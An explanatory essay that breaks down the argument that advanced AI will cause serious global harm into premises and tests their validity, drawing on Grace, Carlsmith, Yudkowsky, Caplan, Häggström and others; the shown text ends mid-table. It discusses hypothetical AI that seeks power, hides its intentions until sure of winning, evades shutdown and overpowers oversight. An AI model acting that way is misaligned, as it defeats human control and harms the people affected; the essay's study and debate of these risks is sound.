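# Testing the premises of the argument that advanced AI will cause serious global harm

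## What is the argument, and what are its premises?

Many researchers and public figures have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to do the world lasting harm once it equals or surpasses humans at intellectual work. In its simplest form, the argument is that people will build machines as capable as themselves, and later machines far more capable. Some of those machines will pursue goals over long periods, those goals will conflict with ours, nobody will intervene in time, and the machines will achieve their goals.

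*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the worry to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Computer scientists later took it up, beginning with Alan Turing in 1951. In 1960, Norbert Wiener saw how hard it would be to match "the purpose put into the machine" to what people really want. I. J. Good added in 1966 that machines able to improve themselves might escape control. The worry became the subject of a very public dispute in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

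A number like that depends on several claims, and two people who react to it in opposite ways may disagree about only one of them. In ordinary debate, people tend to leave some of these claims unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. The models had to infer those premises by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent, so the exact share is uncertain. But guests also left about a third of their causal claims (claims about what leads to what) unstated, and the argument about AI is full of causal claims, which is a reason to write it out.

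### The six steps

A working form of the argument has six steps.

1. People build human-level AI, meaning a computer system that matches capable people across nearly all intellectual work. The step is there because a machine that is good only at chess cannot run a company or a war.

2. Far more capable AI follows, up to superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. People already cope with rivals of their own ability, and a lopsided contest is another matter. An amateur who sits down against a modern chess program cannot say which move will lose the game, only that one of them will.

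3. Some of this AI acts as an agent with long-range goals. An agent is goal-directed: it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the everyday case of someone who wants to be in New York, and so buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. Without this step the AI might be a very good calculator, with no plans for anyone to get in the way of.

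4. Those goals conflict with human interests, despite training. A powerful agent that wanted what people want would be a help. The conflict need not be obvious at the start. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, until there is too little energy for both projects.

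5. People do not stop it in time. Carmakers recall cars with bad brakes, and a fault that somebody catches early does limited damage. "Stopping" here includes refusing to build a system as well as switching it off.

6. It can overcome resistance and do lasting global harm. Bad intentions are not enough. A toddler in a rage wants its way as badly as any tyrant does, and the house is still standing afterwards.

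Steps 3 and 4 set this worry apart from the ordinary fear of accidents. Carlsmith compares it with a nuclear meltdown. The contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or plan to defeat the cleanup crew, the way an agent whose goals conflict with ours might.

Defences of the later steps rely on a few technical ideas. One is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, we cannot assume that a more intelligent machine will be kinder.

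Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that even a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems would have a use for money, which pays for research assistants and computing equipment.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want. Bales et al. illustrate the difficulty with King Midas, who was ruined when his wish was granted exactly as he worded it.

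### Validity, soundness and conditional probability

An argument, in the definition that a logic course at Texas A&M University uses, is a set of statements in which someone affirms one, the conclusion, on the basis of the others, the premises. Here is a small one:

- The river will come over its bank tonight.
- If the river comes over its bank, the pump will fail.
- If the river comes over its bank and the pump fails, the cellar will flood.
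- So the cellar will flood tonight.

This argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true as well. It would still be valid if the river were dry, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example in which all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. That argument is valid but not sound, since a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true.

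Nobody knows tonight whether the river will rise, so we need to ask how probable each premise is, and on what assumption. Suppose the pump fails on one ordinary night in a hundred, but on one in two nights when the river is over its bank, because the storm that raises the river also tends to cut the electricity. The one in two is a conditional probability, which is the probability of a claim on the assumption that other claims are true. In symbols it is P(pump fails | river over its bank), where the bar means "given that". Anyone worried about the cellar needs this figure rather than the one in a hundred, which applies to nights when the river stays within its bank.

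The six steps work the same way. To judge step 4, a reader supposes that steps 1 to 3 have happened and asks how likely a conflict of goals would then be. Someone who doubts that human-level AI is coming can still give step 4 a high conditional probability. Forecasts are often conditional too. In a January 2026 essay that Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continues, which he called uncertain. A sceptic who expects progress to stall does not contradict him, because his forecast applies only if progress continues.

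### How published versions cut the chain

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, outlined the basic case in three steps to look for holes in it. She starts by supposing that people build superhuman AI, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

Her first step is that any given system of this sort is likely to be goal-directed, for three reasons. Goal-directed systems are worth money. Machine-learning training may also produce them unintentionally. Finally, according to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent choices has some reason to make them consistent, so a slightly goal-directed system may become more so.

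The second step is that the outcomes these systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. People have no usable way to give a machine human goals, and goals that differ from ours may conflict intensely with ours. However, it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while but disastrous in the long run. For example, a system whose only goal is to maximise company revenue might earn its owners a lot of money before it had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Grace adds that even if humanity agreed on an acceptable goal, developers know of no procedure for giving a powerful system that specific goal.

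Her third step is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, either because AI destroys humanity rapidly or because it accumulates power and resources until it controls what happens.

Other writers divide the reasoning differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, manage with two premises (AI will become extremely powerful; if it does, it will destroy humanity), while Carlsmith has six, running from the feasibility of such systems to existential catastrophe, each after the first conditional on the ones before it. Against the working form, the three versions line up roughly like this:

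| Working form | Grace | Cappelen and colleagues | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI | Starting supposition | Premise one | Premises 1 and 2 |
| 2. Far more capable AI | Starting supposition, in a mild form | Premise one | Part of premise 1 |
| 3. Agents with long-range goals | First step | Premise two | Premises 1 and 2 |
| 4. Goals that conflict with ours | Second step | Premise two | Premises 3 and 4 |
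| 5. People do not stop it | No separate step | Both premises | Premise 5 |
| 6. It prevails and does lasting harm | Third step | Premise two | Premises 5 and 6 |

The fifth row is awkward because no line in Grace's outline says that people would fail to switch off a misbehaving system. A reader who thinks they would switch it off has to object to her third step instead. The two-premise version leaves room for human intervention at two points, since people might ban dangerous research before very powerful AI exists, or might detect and disable dangerous systems afterwards. Because the versions divide the argument differently, a claim that "the second premise" fails is ambiguous unless the critic names the version.

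### Which conclusion?

"AI will cause global harm" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

Serious global harm is the weakest version of the conclusion. For a rough sense of scale, Cappelen and colleagues use "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more, and Carlsmith uses a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage in one of his premises.

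Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment in a way that allows for survival and even material prosperity. Disempowerment also doesn't require a battle. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, a paper on gradual disempowerment, argue that human influence over the economy, culture and politics could erode little by little until the loss was effectively irreversible. Carlsmith includes a separate premise that such a loss would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question of value.

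Extinction means no humans are left. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from irreversible collapse, in which some people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation.

Public statements often group different harms together. More than 800 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. According to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), their fears ranged from mass unemployment to the erosion of human control and, for some, extinction. Grouping these fears is a reasonable way to gather signatures, but it makes it hard to tell what anyone has to prove.

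How strong the premises must be depends on the conclusion. If the conclusion is extinction, step 6 must mean that AI can cause the death of everyone, everywhere. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this is a demanding claim. Populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt, so anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail as well as how the disaster began. For serious global harm, step 6 need only mean that AI can do very great damage before people regain control. Step 4 can also be weaker, since the AI's goals need only conflict with ours over some things that matter, and step 2 may hardly be necessary. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of merely human-level AIs control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, which they think could be dangerous enough.

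Extinction would itself be a serious global harm, so serious global harm is at least as probable as extinction over the same period. Critics therefore need to say which conclusion they dispute. Showing that some people would always survive in remote places does not rule out disempowerment. Defenders blur the same distinction when they treat evidence that AI could cause an expensive disaster as proof that it could cause human extinction. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years, so someone who finds it far too high can still consistently expect a catastrophe that most people survive.

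### Three kinds of criticism

One objection to the argument is that all its premises could be true and the harm might still not occur. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises this kind of objection to one step in the argument. He argues that even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it however much it harms others. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A defender can fill this gap by adding the premise that the AI would lack such scruples, but that premise would also need support.

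Another way is to deny a premise. For example, someone might think that scientific barriers will keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, a possibility Cappelen and colleagues examine. That person rejects step 2 and doesn't need to dispute the remaining steps, at least if the conclusion depends on AI being extremely powerful.

A more modest critic says that a premise is less certain than its defenders claim. Grace, after listing gaps in the argument, still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Any real doubt is enough to answer someone who offers the argument as proof. However, Bales and his co-authors advise readers to take such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof, and a critic has to say how large the doubt is when answering someone who puts the risk at 10%.

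Refuting this argument would not show that its conclusion is false, because AI could cause serious global harm in other ways. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists the reasoning about competent agents with bad goals as one of ten arguments. Another is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies. A third compares humanity to a child monarch, who holds all the official power but is far less competent than the advisers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) likewise treats accidents and misuse, such as AI helping someone create a novel and highly lethal pathogen, as a pathway separate from AI with misaligned goals, so a person could reject steps 3 and 4 and still have reason to worry about accidents and misuse.

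## Does the conclusion follow if every premise is true?

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan listed disasters he thought unlikely, including AI turning against humanity, and challenged people who worry about one possible disaster but not others to explain the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is probably the argument's best-known advocate, replied in *So Far* with four claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan denied two, including the claim that the others add up to a serious problem, so he was partly disputing the argument's validity.

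### Four claims and four answers

Yudkowsky's claims, slightly simplified, were these:

1. Orthogonality: intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. Instrumental convergence: an AI doesn't have to hate you to hurt you. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Your body contains atoms it could use. It would also have reason to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until it was nearly certain of winning.
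3. Rapid capability gain: in scenarios that seem more plausible than not, there is a possibility that AIs improve very fast, or end up far ahead of us, or both.
4. Claims 1 to 3 together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) is not automatically nice, does harmful things by default, and will have ways to reach great intelligence and power.

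In a reply also titled *So Far*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of claim 1 too full of jargon to judge. He accepted claim 2 outright. He rejected claim 3 "at least in spirit" because he saw no reason to find either scenario plausible. He added that the claim was hard to deny if taken literally, since there is a "possibility" of such things in every scenario. He wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame (the two later made a bet).

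He rejected claim 4 because "not automatically nice" seemed a weak reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice, including humans. To make the conclusion follow, he suggested replacing claim 1 with "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice" (1′).

Caplan has a point about the wording, which gets stronger between the first three claims and the fourth. "Not automatically nice" becomes harmful "by default", and a possibility of rapid gains becomes routes to power that AI "will have". Claim 2 partly justifies the change. If most goals give an AI reason to take what people need, then an AI with a carelessly chosen goal would probably do harm. But engineers will presumably try to choose carefully, and none of the first three claims is about how well they will do. In Yudkowsky's favour, claim 4 is fairly modest. People insure houses that will probably never burn down,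 and a problem can likewise be critical even if disaster is unlikely.

Premise 1′ closes only part of the gap. A dangerously un-nice AI also needs the power to do great damage, and under claim 3 it is only possible that it would have that power. Claim 3 must therefore also be strengthened, to a non-trivial chance that an un-nice AI gets far ahead of us. If neither chance is tiny, and claim 2 explains why such an AI would use its power against us, then there is a real chance of great harm. To call this a critical problem, we also need the value judgement that such a chance is worth serious effort to reduce.

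The new premise also covers AIs made un-nice on purpose, and Caplan finds it plausible only because many governments will build them. A weapon that does exactly what a dictator orders would make 1′ true, but it would not be a case of step 4 in the working form, where an AI's goals conflict with ours despite training. Caplan finds such AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have. He is even slightly reassured by a larger role for AI, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics. However, the comparison works only if AIs don't become vastly more capable than governments, which is the subject of claim 3. Once we repair the logic, the two men mostly disagree about a premise.

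Yudkowsky's post also gave reasons to think the problem is hard to solve, which Caplan's reply did not address. Rockets undergo stresses that bridge-building methods can't handle, and superhuman intelligence might strain machine-learning methods in the same way. An AI might be impossible to fix after a failure, like a probe on its way to Neptune whose repair system has failed. As in cryptography, something intelligent may be searching for holes in the safety measures. And people trying to build AGI, he says, take less care than engineers building a bridge. These arguments are about how likely engineers are to fail, which the numbered claims leave out. Yudkowsky gives them before forecasting that, on the present track, AI will destroy everything we value, so his forecast depends heavily on these analogies.

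### From "could" to "will"

Premises about what is possible support only a conclusion about what is possible. G stands for "a superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours" and H for "the superintelligence does serious harm". The symbol ◇ means "possibly" and □ means "necessarily".

- From ◇G and □(G → H), it follows that ◇H.
- From ◇G and □(G → H), it does not follow that H.

The flooded cellar example works the same way. In a dry August, it is still possible that the river will overflow tonight, and if it does, the cellar will flood. Both statements are true, but they show only that the cellar could flood, which is too unlikely in a dry month to justify moving the furniture upstairs.

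The chance of harm is at least P(G) × P(H | G), where G is AI having conflicting goals and H is harm. Even if conflicting goals made harm certain, we would know only that harm is at least as likely as conflicting goals. If all we know about conflicting goals is that they are possible, P(G) could be one in two or one in a billion.

The orthogonality thesis is a premise of this weak kind. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, describes it as a claim about which designs are possible, which implies nothing about what a researcher on Earth would want to build. He argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that at least one of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be true. This counts every mind once, however unlikely anyone is to build it, so it doesn't show which minds people are likely to build.

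People easily forget the restriction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three readings of the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that high intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A stronger reading is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence tells us almost nothing about goals, so AI will almost certainly be hostile, because few of all possible goals are compatible with human existence. The essay objects that people defend the weakest reading and then reason from a stronger one. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls were tiny, and a comment under one may have swayed the answers, but they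 suggest that the name confuses people.

The essay also quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles asks why, without some specific reason, we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space. One reason is that developers are aiming at it, since hardly any of them want to destroy the world. They may still miss, but a defender needs evidence about training, rather than a count of possible minds, to show that they probably will. The mild thesis is still useful against anyone who feels sure that an intelligent machine must be kind.

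The same slip can affect the premise about control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They conclude that superintelligence poses an existential risk. Cannon presented the paper on the forum LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* A commenter objected that nearly everyone who worries about AI believes only that it *could* escape control, and that a smaller group thinks the probability is unacceptably high. The reply was that the paper did mean "definitely", and that without this the argument "has a different shape".

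A defender might answer that a "risk" is only a chance of something bad, so "could" is enough. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reads the conclusion as claiming only a probability above zero. That reading makes the conclusion easy to reach but very weak. Häggström's own estimate is around 10% over the next hundred years, and he supports it with a book of further reasons.

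### One word, two meanings

An argument equivocates when a key word changes its meaning, and Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" does so here. They read the control premise as being about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence but more of it. They think the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense of the word but deny that the two can be combined.

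They then try reading "intelligence" as general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to think it a waste of a life. It is unclear why a far more intelligent machine could not do the same, so orthogonality would need new arguments.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not dangerous, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it runs on electricity and that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is. A machine that can widen its view as the general does seems to have general intelligence, not just instrumental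 intelligence. To Müller and Cannon, it seems arbitrary that in the usual story an advanced Go program can realise that it will lose if somebody turns it off, but can never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a blunter version of the complaint. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he objects that the AI in the argument is supposed to be clever enough to destroy the world and yet follow its rules blindly.

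Häggström, a mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine can think about ethics as well as anyone, but it needs some standard for judging what it thinks about. If a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result and will nearly always keep its goal. It might switch under duress. Häggström imagines a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser converts to ecology, and offering 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser accepts because converting would result in more paperclips. Likewise, the Go program can consider whether keeping promises is better and conclude that it isn't, because its own standard values only Go.

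Dung makes the same distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, arguing that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world but not care about their recommendations.

This seems to answer the charge of equivocation. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, it can mean that in both premises. Yudkowsky adds that definitions don't change what a machine can do. A machine that could build structures around a star to collect its energy would be just as powerful even if philosophers refused to call it intelligent. Müller and Cannon's question about reflection still matters, but it raises a doubt about whether the orthogonality thesis is true of such machines.

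The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is a bit circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

He also admits that most of his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but does not rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three conditions held, humans might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure.

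Moral realism by itself is quite popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards it. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it. But Dung argues that even strong internalism offers no protection, because it only concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude only that its declaration wasn't sincere. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, finding "a decent chance" that humans and AI would share values if moral truths are real. This isn't certain, partly because people and machines would still have to discover those truths.

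The meaning of "goal-directed" may shift in a similar way. Grace points out that the kind of goal-directedness that businesses pay for, or that training produces, may not be the kind that implies a zealous drive to control the universe. If so, evidence for the first kind would not establish the second.

### Writing the argument out in full

One way to find a missing premise is to number the steps. A LessWrong user called utilitymonster did this for the view, held at MIRI under its earlier name of the Singularity Institute, that AGI leads to catastrophe by default. In outline, the version in *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk* runs:

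- An AI will jump very quickly to superintelligence, and it will maximise a goal function (a fixed measure of success).
- Such an AI will gain a decisive advantage unless people use adequate controls, and they won't.
- With that advantage it will ruin civilisation, unless its goals stably align with ours.
- Its goals won't align unless the first team to build it makes adequate preparations, and the team will fail to.
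- So civilisation will be ruined shortly after the jump.

The argument is almost valid, but its conclusion includes "shortly after", and no premise is about how long the ruin would take. If controls count as "adequate" only when they work, the first half of the second line is true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on the prediction that people won't use controls that work.

Commenters found other weak points. One was unsure that the AI would maximise a goal function at all. Another asked where the premise about aligned goals came from. A third observed that governments and corporations are not friendly to us either, yet mostly let people live normal lives. A fourth pointed out that a society might choose to go slowly, which the argument's first line assumes won't happen.

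Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a later version of the argument, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for one with explicit premises and a conclusion. It concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can. Three premises describe a "strong default" in the absence of breakthroughs: such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival as an end; they won't value it as an end; and developers will soon make them capable enough to kill all humans. Another premise is that the necessary breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination very likely won't come in time.

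The remaining premise, "Conditional Ruin", is that if the defaults hold and breakthroughs are very unlikely, then early systems of this sort will very likely kill everyone. It links the other premises to the conclusion. Bensinger concedes that a critic could accept all three defaults and deny that they are jointly strong enough. If three claims each have a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is about 73%, and people may disagree about whether that is "very likely". He could stipulate that a "strong default" is one strong enough for Conditional Ruin to hold. That would make the argument valid, but it would also make the three defaults harder to establish.

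Bensinger's version also exposes a gap in the usual appeal to instrumental convergence. For extinction to follow, many goals must give an AI reason to kill everyone when it gets the chance, not just reason to seek resources. Bensinger adds that people actually come to expect ruin by weighing many lines of evidence, not by deduction. A flaw in his numbered version would therefore not refute the case for expecting ruin.

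Sometimes the premises support only part of the conclusion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, analyse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They find that the book's title claim depends on four premises all being true: current techniques can reach superintelligence, it won't be aligned with human survival, it will overpower oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an international treaty against building superintelligence. This requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues for these claims much less fully.

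The six-step working form also has gaps. Step 6 is only that AI *can* overcome resistance and do lasting harm, not that it will. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which restates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument as separate propositions, puts both claims in one proposition, that a sufficiently superior intelligence will have a decisive advantage *and* will determine the fate of the world. The working form needs an extra premise, that an agent whose goals conflict with ours in a way that favours doing lasting global harm will do it if it can and nobody stops it. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking apply to this premise.

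The steps must also be about the same AI, or the same group of AIs acting together. Some snakes are venomous and some grow to seven metres, but no venomous snake grows that long. The six-step argument is valid if it includes the extra premise and every step is about the same AI or group.

### A checklist for validity

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives advice on writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It recommends only two rules of inference. If A is true and B is true, then "A and B" is true. If A is true, and A implies B, then B is true. Writers should also state the claim that links the premises to the conclusion. For example, three emergency tasks that take seven days in total will get a system offline within seven days only if each starts as soon as the last one ends. For arguments about AI, in either direction,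 the following checks catch most mistakes:

1. Write the conclusion first, including how bad the harm is and by when. If "everyone" or "soon" appears there, find the premise it comes from.
2. Circle every "can", "could" and "possible". If the conclusion contains "will" or "probably", look for a premise that justifies the change.
3. Replace "intelligence", "goal" and "control" with definitions, keep them fixed, and see whether you still believe each premise.
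4. Check that "it" refers to the same AI in every line.
5. State the linking premise, and look for a case in which all the other premises are true and the conclusion is false.
6. Look for premises that are true only by definition, or that nobody would accept without already believing the conclusion.
7. If the conclusion is that somebody should act, look for premises about what the action would achieve and why it is worth the cost.

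## Is "it will happen some day" the same as "it is guaranteed"?

A premise such as "people will build human-level AI" has four possible readings:

1. It is possible in principle, because no law of nature forbids it.
2. It will happen at some time, however long that takes.
3. It will happen by a stated date, say 2050.
4. It is certain, because nothing could prevent it.

An event that is certain, or that will happen by 2050, will happen at some time, and any event that will happen is possible. None of the reverse inferences is valid. Suppose a woman is in fact going to win the lottery next Saturday. Her win will happen by a stated date, but it isn't certain, because the balls could fall differently.

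### Evidence for each reading

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine and people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Such an emulation would be human-level AI. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use those processes. Other critics doubt that an emulation would have a mind, but Chalmers sets this doubt aside by measuring intelligence purely by behavior.

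This is a strong case that brain emulation is possible, but Chalmers's argument also requires that people gain the ability to do it "before long". Physics can't establish that, so he points to steady progress in simulating biological machines. *Wizards and prophets of AI* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow "given the right knowledge", but people might never acquire that knowledge.

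The second reading depends on whether people will keep trying and whether anything will stop them for good. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters", and he counts disasters, disinclination and active prevention as defeaters. He keeps the list narrow on purpose, because if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, his claim that it will happen absent defeaters would be trivially true.

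A dated claim requires evidence about speed. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that forecasts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model bases its forecast on measurements of how long a coding task AI can handle. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, allowed decades for each later step up to superintelligence, and added the periods to date his conclusion. Anyone who wants the six-step argument to end in harm by 2100 also has to add up the time for each step, since human-level AI that arrived in December 2099 would leave little time for the other steps.

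A dated prediction can also fail without ruling out the undated one. I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted runaway machine intelligence by 2021, in an article he later marked obsolete. These failures are evidence against the forecasting methods, but only weak evidence that such machines will never be built. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100.

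To show that the outcome is certain, a defender must rule out everything that could prevent it, including nuclear war. Chalmers thinks nothing we know about AI itself could rule out all of these possibilities. A 2012 blog post also called *The Singularity* lists inevitability separately from the claims that machine intelligence will explode and that it will be unfriendly. This is sensible because a critic can reject inevitability and still think the other two claims are probably true.

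### A small chance every year

People sometimes reason that anything with a real chance of happening each year must happen eventually. Suppose human-level AI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it doesn't arrive for *n* years is 0.98^*n*, so the chance that it arrives within *n* years is 1 − 0.98^*n*. This is about 64% by year 50 and 87% by year 100. It approaches 100% as *n* grows but never reaches it.

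However, this assumes the yearly chance stays at 2% forever. Suppose instead that it starts at 2% and shrinks by 2% of its value each year, to 1.96% in the second year and 1.92% in the third.

| Time allowed | Yearly chance stays at 2% | Yearly chance shrinks by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 17% |
| 50 years | 64% | 47% |
| 100 years | 87% | 58% |
| 200 years | 98% | 63% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | 63% |

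The two columns are nearly the same after a decade, but in the second, human-level AI has a more than one in three chance of never arriving, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero.

A formula used in the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains the figure of 63%. A hazard rate is the chance, per month or per year, that something happens if it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the rates over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability that the thing happens during that period is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. Gan applies this to catastrophes. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The formula also works for inventions. The shrinking chances add up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.98) = 1, and 1 − e^(−1) is about 63%. (An exact year-by-year calculation gives 63.4%.) If the chance stays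 at 2%, the sum grows without limit, and the probability approaches 100%.

So the answer depends on whether the yearly chances add up to a finite total. If the chance shrank by 10% a year instead, the total would be only 0.2, and the probability of human-level AI ever arriving would be about 18%. But some shrinking chances still make an event practically certain eventually. If the chance is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the total has no limit. Even then, it would take hundreds of trillions of years for the probability to reach 50%, so knowing that the event is practically certain eventually doesn't help much with planning for this century.

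The 2% is only an example, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI far sooner than it implies. Whether human-level AI arrives "some day" depends on how that chance changes later, and several things could reduce it.

One is a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. It would last until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, so even if it worked perfectly, it might only delay superintelligence. A ban may also become less effective over time. In the baseline model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause, but less than six after both have complied for two years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving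 during a pause, AI could advance explosively once it ends. In that case the yearly chance would fall for a while and then jump above its old level. He also lists the opposite danger, that a pause meant to be brief becomes permanent.

A collapse of civilisation would cut the chance too, perhaps to almost nothing, but survivors might rebuild.

Technical limits work differently, because we may not know whether there are any. Suppose there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible, and a 2% yearly chance of success if it is possible. Then the probability that it ever arrives is at most 90%. A long run of failures should also make us more pessimistic. After a century without success, the probability that it is impossible would rise from 10% to about 46%, and the estimated chance of success in the following year would fall from 1.8% to 1.1%. Doubt about whether human-level AI is possible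 should shrink when machines keep doing things that people thought they couldn't do.

### Why the arrival date affects the later premises

If an obstacle only delays human-level AI, step 1 is still true in the sense that it will happen some day, but the delay can change the rest of the argument. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. He told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Bostrom builds the same idea into his model, in which the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe falls as safety work advances.

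This affects the calculation. Suppose human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving early, a 30% chance of arriving late and a 10% chance of never arriving. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that nobody has solved alignment by then if it arrives early, and a 20% chance if it arrives late.

| Arrival | Probability | Alignment unsolved at that point | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
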